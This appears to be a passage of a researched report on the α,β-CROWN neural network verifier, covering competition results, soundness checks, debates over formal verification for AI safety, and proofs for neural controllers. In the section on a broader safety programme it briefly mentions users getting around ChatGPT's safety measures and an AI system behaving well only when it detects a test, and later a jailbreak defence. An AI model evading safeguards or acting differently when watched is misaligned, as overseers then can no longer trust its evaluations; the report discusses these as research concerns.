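Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built Vibecheck over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It combines several established techniques, including α-CROWN-style slope optimization. Its result suggests that a small team with a coding agent can now get close to a verifier that took six years to develop, at least when the main ideas are public. More than half of α,β-CROWN's lead in the main track came from one traffic-sign benchmark, where it found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22.

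Results on ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons each, may be the best evidence of overall progress. Early verification runs on these networks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 α,β-CROWN solved all 186 instances, each within the 116-second limit and many in about two seconds. Vibecheck and PyRAT also solved all 186.

SuperSimple, a 2026 baseline entry from RWTH Aachen University, gives a rough idea of how much α,β-CROWN's results depend on splitting. It looks for counterexamples and then runs CROWN and α-CROWN through auto_LiRPA, but never splits. It proved 544 properties, against 1,982 for α,β-CROWN, though part of the gap is because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor. On a malware-detection benchmark, however, it proved 120 properties to α,β-CROWN's 121, so some of the competition's problems no longer need an advanced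 verifier.

Xiangru Zhong, a student at Illinois, led the team with Zhang in 2025 and 2026. All the team members in those years were at Illinois, but the organizers also credit UCLA, Drexel, Duke and RWTH Aachen for the tool.

### Home benchmarks and tuning

Participants propose many of the benchmarks themselves, and Zhang's team proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 in the 2026 main track. On those seven, Vibecheck's total was slightly higher than α,β-CROWN's, 646.1 to 643.9. α,β-CROWN won the track because of the other 17, where it had or shared the top score on each.

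Tuning is a more serious concern. Teams choose their own settings and can vary them by benchmark. They must do this before the organizers release the final test instances, so they can't tune to those exact instances, but many benchmarks return from year to year. An engineer with a new network has no such chance to prepare. NeuralSAT's developers say that their tool needs no tuning, which makes its second place in 2025 more impressive. In both 2025 and 2026, the organizers listed reducing tuning as a goal for future contests.

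To build a new benchmark for 2026, Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen ran α,β-CROWN in its standard configuration, without tuning, on 60,000 robustness problems, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It failed to finish on only 5% of them. However, the networks came from certified training, which makes them easier to verify, and the failure rate on one of them was still 14%.

### How the organizers detect wrong answers

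The 150-point penalty should discourage guessing, since guessing raises a tool's score on average only if it is right more than 15 times in 16. But the organizers usually don't know the correct answer in advance, so a tool that reports a false proof gets 10 points if nobody finds a counterexample.

One of the 2026 benchmarks, which Zhang's team proposed, contains 200 instances about vision Transformers. The team had removed most instances for which an attack could find a counterexample. Act, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported that all 200 properties held, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. No tool found a counterexample, so all these answers counted as correct, and Act scored 100 to α,β-CROWN's 61.5. Act's answers may all be right, but it gave ten incorrect answers on other benchmarks, and on a set of image classifiers it proved only 35 properties, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN.

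Zhang's group and its UCLA collaborators developed SoundnessBench to address this problem. Its networks contain planted counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find, so any proof a verifier reports for one of these instances is wrong. NeuralSAT gave eight incorrect answers on the 2026 version, which is the 60-instance benchmark in the scoring example above.

α,β-CROWN's only incorrect answer of 2026 was also on SoundnessBench, its own team's test. No other tool solved that instance, and the organizers list its true answer as unknown. The error was therefore probably an invalid counterexample, since a false proof would have come to light only if another tool had found a valid one. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester contributed an independent check, a benchmark of 100 logic puzzles with known answers, encoded as networks. α,β-CROWN solved all 100 correctly.

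### Rounding errors

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round, so a bound slightly below zero can be computed as slightly above it, which would make the verifier unsound. Rounding matters little when a bound is 0.2 from zero, but it could change the result when the bound is a millionth from zero. PyRAT's developers say their tool accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor. Zhang's team offers 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic but doesn't claim in its competition entry to account for rounding.

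Rounding also affects the network being verified. In 2025 the organizers found that the same counterexample could violate a specification on one machine and satisfy it on another. They published a second ranking that allowed an error of one millionth, and α,β-CROWN won that too, by 1,600.0 to 1,360.1. Its answers hadn't changed, but its score rose because rivals that had beaten it on some benchmarks lost points.

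When a tolerance loosens a specification, one tool might prove the original property while another finds a counterexample to the looser version, and both would count as correct. For 2026 the organizers therefore required the input of every counterexample to meet the specification exactly, and they recalculated the output with a fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property outright, the counterexample can also show that another tool's proof is false. If it violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still receives its points, but the counterexample can't be used to reject another tool's proof.

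Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, since the reference calculation also rounds and borderline cases can still be judged either way. The rule also covers only counterexamples, which anyone can test by running the network once. A proof in this competition is just a verifier's report that the property holds, and such reports made up more than 60% of α,β-CROWN's correct answers in 2026.

Other tools often reach the same result as α,β-CROWN, which is some reassurance, but less when they use similar methods and so might make the same mistakes. A stronger safeguard would be for each verifier to output a proof that a small, separate program could check. Several groups are working on this, including NeuralSAT's developers, and the organizers describe it as a longer-term goal for the competition.

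## Zhang's case for formal verification, and the objections

Zhang argues that some AI systems need a proof of safety but many don't. In an undated interview with Schmidt Sciences, probably from 2023, he calls formal verification "overkill" for advertising and product recommendations, because a guarantee takes a lot of work. He considers it essential for aircraft and medical devices, and says a lack of verification tools would keep AI out of such systems. He expects the manufacturer to do the verification. A carmaker would verify a driving network before putting it into production, as it would test any other software, and the verifier would not run in the car. In the 2024 article by Wyllie, Zhang also names medical diagnosis and financial trading as areas where a wrong output could do serious harm.

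Some broader statements in the article are Wyllie's own. She writes that the field aims to prove that a network will behave as intended "in all possible scenarios", and that Zhang's team is working towards "guaranteed safe AI in mission-critical domains". In the interview, Zhang gives a narrower example of an aircraft control system that stays safe when sensor readings deviate slightly from what its designers expected.

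### A more ambitious programme and its critics

"Guaranteed safe AI" is also the name of a much broader research programme, which *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed five months before Wyllie's article. The programme's goal is to provide guarantees for AI systems in general, including systems more intelligent than people. The paper's 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Clark Barrett (a co-author of Reluplex), but not Zhang.

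Their programme has three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier proves that the system meets the specification in that model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. α,β-CROWN is a verifier, so somebody else has to supply the world model and the specification. The elevator example at the start of this report had no world model, because its specification limited only the network's command and didn't cover what the aircraft did next.

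To show the limits of testing, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. A system might also behave well only when it detects a test. They compare AI with bridges: about 25% of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory helped bring the rate below 0.4%. But this comparison supports better engineering theory in general, since bridge engineers work with estimates and safety margins. Max Tegmark, a co-author, goes further in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, arguing that artificial general intelligence (AGI) without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal. Zhang proposes no such law in the interview or in Wyllie's article.

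Andrew Dickson argues against the programme in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). His main objection is that a proof applies to symbols, which may not match the physical world. NASA's engineers used a verification tool to show that bugs would not cause the Perseverance rover's Mars landing software to fail. The proof did not cover a short circuit in the computer or the landing itself. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the failure risk of Mars missions to software, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk.

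He adds that most threats people worry about are too complex to model. Proving that a new virus is harmless would require simulating its effect on a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Even with a valid proof, a buyer would need to know that the physical machine is the one the proof describes.

Dickson nevertheless expects verification of approximate models to help make cars and drones safer, which is close to Zhang's position. They differ mainly in how they describe the result. Zhang says a verified control system can "guarantee that the flight under control is safe", whereas on Dickson's account the guarantee covers only a model of the flight.

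Steve Omohundro, who with Tegmark wrote one of the papers Dickson criticizes, replied in the LessWrong discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. He also cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and AI has since reached that level. This makes proofs easier to produce, but Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proving, and thinks the harder problems are modelling the world and writing the specification.

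### Proofs about controllers

Zhang's work on control best shows what a proof can offer a physical system. He and researchers at MIT, the Toyota Research Institute and UCLA trained neural controllers and proved them stable, meaning that the system returns to its target from any starting state in a known region. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai et al., 2024) describes the method.

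The proof uses a Lyapunov function V, which resembles energy: it is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If x is the present state and g(x) the next one, the proof has to show that

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x)

for some fixed κ above zero. V then shrinks by at least that fraction at every step, and the system approaches its target. In a simple example from the paper, a controller moves a point on a plane one-tenth of the way to the centre at each step, so g(x) = 0.9x. If V is the squared distance from the centre, it falls to 0.81 of its previous value, which satisfies the condition with κ = 0.1.

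The system must also stay where the condition holds. Earlier methods proved the condition throughout a box and then certified only the largest region of the form "V below some limit" that fitted inside. If the box in the example runs from −1 to 1 in both directions, that region is a circle covering 79% of it, even though the controller works from the corners too. Yang and colleagues instead require every state x in the box B to satisfy

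[V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) is in B] or V(x) ≥ ρ

The certified region is the set of states in the box where V is below ρ. The last part of the condition exempts all other states, so the verifier does no unnecessary work on states the guarantee won't cover. α,β-CROWN checks the condition over the whole box, and a search finds the largest ρ for which the proof succeeds. In the example, any ρ above 2 certifies the entire box.

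The researchers applied the method to these simulated systems:

| System | What the controller observes | Variables in the proof | Neurons in the controller's layers | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Full state | 2 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 33 seconds |
| Vehicle following a path | Full state | 2 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | 39 seconds |
| Quadrotor in two dimensions | Full state | 6 | 8, 8 | 1.1 hours |
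| Pendulum | Angle only | 4 | 8, 8, 8 | 94 seconds |
| Quadrotor in two dimensions | Six lidar distances | 8 | 8, 8 | 8.9 hours |

When the controller can't observe the full state, a second network estimates it, and the proof has to include the estimation errors as extra variables. Yang and colleagues say their proofs are the first for neural controllers in such systems.

The guarantees cover limited regions. For the quadrotor with lidar, the certified region lies inside a box where the height is within 0.1 metres of the target and the tilt within 36 degrees. In simulation, the controller recovered from many states outside the certified region. The proof also assumes the equations of motion are exact and only the starting state is uncertain, so it leaves out wind and sensor noise.

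*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial from Zhang's group, shows how to relax that assumption. The method adds the disturbance as another input with a known range and proves a modified condition for every combination of state and disturbance. This proves that the system stays in the region. It partly answers Dickson, because the model can differ from the world as long as its error stays within the stated range. Measurements are needed to check that it does, and each new disturbance adds variables to the proof.

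The tutorial treats safety separately from stability. A barrier function h is at least zero on the safe states and negative elsewhere. If h can't decrease when it reaches zero, a system that starts in a safe state stays in one. The group writes both the safety and stability conditions as inequalities over a box of states, so an engineer can switch from one to the other by changing a few lines of code.

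Engineers can also ask which states a system could reach within a fixed time. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) presents four tools for this task on 12 benchmarks, in a friendly competition without a ranking. One of them, CROWN-Reach by Zhong and Zhang, combines CROWN's bounds on the controller with polynomial approximations of the physics. In one benchmark, the car in front brakes suddenly, and the tool has to determine whether the car behind keeps a safe distance for five seconds. The controller has five layers of 20 neurons, and the following car's initial speed varies only from 30 to 30.2. A proof would therefore cover one manoeuvre under narrow conditions and would not show that the controller drives safely in general.

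The aviation benchmark in ARCH-COMP is closer to a real safety requirement than the ACAS Xu problems in VNN-COMP. Nine small networks generate advice for a pilot to climb or descend, and the tool has to rule out a near collision with another aircraft that holds a constant course. The ACAS Xu problems concern only the advice. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* explains how to check that one network reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. Correct advice in that situation does not prove that the aircraft will never collide. The example works in MATLAB 2026a and later, which shows that α,β-CROWN has reached a commercial engineering package, although the example relies on settings that Zhang's team had already chosen for the competition.

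Other researchers have applied the verifier to a problem closer to certification. Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, argue that regulators hesitate to approve neural controllers because nobody can verify them. Yang and colleagues train a controller and its Lyapunov function together, but a manufacturer would submit a finished controller. Song and colleagues start with the finished system and look for a set of states that it never leaves. α,β-CROWN can prove this for a box by showing that every state in the box leads to another state in it, but the right set is rarely a box. They therefore train a second, reversible network to transform the states so that a box works. This succeeded on all 45 test systems, while a method adapted from earlier work succeeded on none. The result is good evidence that the tool is useful outside Zhang's group, though a regulator's approval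 of a real product would be stronger evidence for his case.

### Whether the method scales

In the interview, Zhang says verifiers could handle only a few hundred neurons five years earlier and can now handle millions. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025), a monograph Zhang co-wrote, also refers to networks with millions of neurons or more than 100 layers.

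However, the number of neurons is a poor predictor of how hard a controller is to verify. The quadrotor controller with lidar has 16 neurons in its two listed layers, half as many as the first pendulum controller, but verification took almost 1,000 times as long. Much of the difficulty comes from the number of variables. If a verifier cuts the range of each variable into ten parts, two variables give 100 boxes and eight give 100 million. α,β-CROWN avoids many of these splits and can process tens of thousands of boxes at once, but Yang and colleagues still name the number of variables as their main limitation and leave controllers that use camera images for future work. Verifiers can handle much larger networks when the proof covers only tiny changes to one photograph, partly because many neurons stay on the same side of zero for all those inputs.

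Language models are larger still, and large ones have hundreds of billions of weights. In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) tested a network with a single hidden layer of 262,144 neurons and more than a billion weights, which take up about 4 gigabytes. At the same precision, 100 billion weights would take up 400 gigabytes before the verifier stored any of its own calculations. Each graphics card in the study had 48 gigabytes of memory.

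Vorobyov and Ilyushin tried two ways of dividing the work between two cards. The first splits both the weights and the bound calculations, and it reduced peak memory per card from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. But for deeper networks they had to use the looser interval bounds in places, and on a six-layer network the final bounds shifted by as much as 792. The second stores the weights in pieces and reassembles one layer at a time. It gave the same bounds as a single card and reduced peak memory by 34% to 39% on wide networks.

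Neither method removes the main obstacle. During branch and bound, the adjustable slopes that α-CROWN keeps for each neuron took up most of the memory, so dividing the weights among more cards would help only a little. Even with more memory, the number of cases would still grow as the verifier splits neurons. A proof about a conversation would also have to cover every reply the model might give and every message a user might send next.

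### Whether anyone can write down the property

Even an unlimited verifier needs a specification of what to prove. Singh and colleagues distinguish local properties, which concern inputs close to one example, from global properties, which don't depend on a particular example. A typical local property is that a classifier still recognizes a photograph of a car after it is rotated a few degrees. Global properties give stronger guarantees, and engineers can write them for an aircraft network because each input is a meaningful quantity, such as distance or speed. They are difficult to write for images and text, where an individual input feature has no clear meaning. Nobody can list the pixel values of every possible photograph of a pedestrian, and proofs about 10,000 test photographs don't cover new images from a car's camera.

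Local robustness can also be a poor substitute for the property people want. Singh and colleagues point out that a classifier that gives every image the same label is perfectly robust but almost useless. They suggest that a safety standard might require a network to meet only a large share of its specifications. They also want developers to monitor the network after release and write new specifications when its inputs change. This plan is more cautious than verifying only before release, and probably more realistic for networks that process images or text.

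Harmlessness in conversation is harder to specify than robustness, because it depends on who reads the answer and what they do with it. Dickson gives the example of a genuine photograph that misleads people when presented out of context. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that harm and causation are hard to formalize. They propose using several specifications at once, or a probability distribution over them, and note that developers can sometimes define harm for a particular setting.

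A commenter in the LessWrong discussion pointed out that the problem arises even in ordinary software. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but proving that it never triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database server would require describing everything the program might affect. Omohundro replied that his aim was to protect infrastructure, for example by proving that a system can't leak its cryptographic keys. This is much easier to specify than the safe behaviour of a general AI system. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another talk published by FAR.AI, supports using AI to build verified software but denies that this can replace work on AI safety.

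Narrow specifications avoid some of Dickson's objections. A critic of his essay on the Alignment Forum pointed out that the proposals include a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens, and that proving this wouldn't require simulating the human body. But the guarantee doesn't cover dangerous sequences that nobody has listed.

Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are fundamental as well as practical. One of Young's reasons is that even simplified versions of the problem of a system checking the meaning of its own outputs are NP-complete. That alone does not show that verification is impractical, since verifying ReLU networks is also NP-complete and α,β-CROWN solves thousands of such problems. The difficulty of stating what people mean by "harmful" is a stronger objection,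 because a faster verifier would not reduce it.

Even when the property is clear, a sound verifier can prove the wrong statement if the code contains a mistake. Yang and colleagues found such an error in another group's verification code for a simulated aircraft. The code should have excluded only a small area around the target, where the largest of the state's coordinates was below 0.1. It used the smallest coordinate instead, and so excluded much of the region it was meant to check. After the other group corrected the code, Yang and colleagues could no longer use it to train a controller for the aircraft successfully.

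### Work on language and vision-language models

Zhang's group uses other methods for language models and for vision-language models, which take both images and text. Zhang's homepage lists *Steering Away from Harm* (2025), an adaptive defence of vision-language models against jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model ignore its safety training. The group also publishes research on attacks.

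SVIP, a protocol by Yifan Sun, Zhang and others, addresses a problem close to Dickson's point about matching a proof to a machine. A customer who pays for answers from a particular open-source language model can't see which model the provider runs, and the provider could save money by substituting a smaller one. SVIP gives the customer a way to check which model was used. The "verifiable" in its full title refers to the model's identity, so an answer that passes the check may still be false or harmful.

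DynaMath (2025) tests mathematical reasoning in vision-language models. Its questions come in different versions, so researchers can see whether a model that solves one version of a problem also solves others. Its purpose resembles that of robustness verification, but it only tests samples. None of DynaMath, SVIP and the jailbreak defence formally proves how a model behaves.

Zhang has also worked on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. In 2024 he co-wrote a paper on making these scores more reliable on unfamiliar inputs. A reward model learns from examples what people prefer, so developers can use it where they can't write a specification. But it is also a neural network and can make mistakes, so a proof that a language model always scores well would be only as reliable as the scores.
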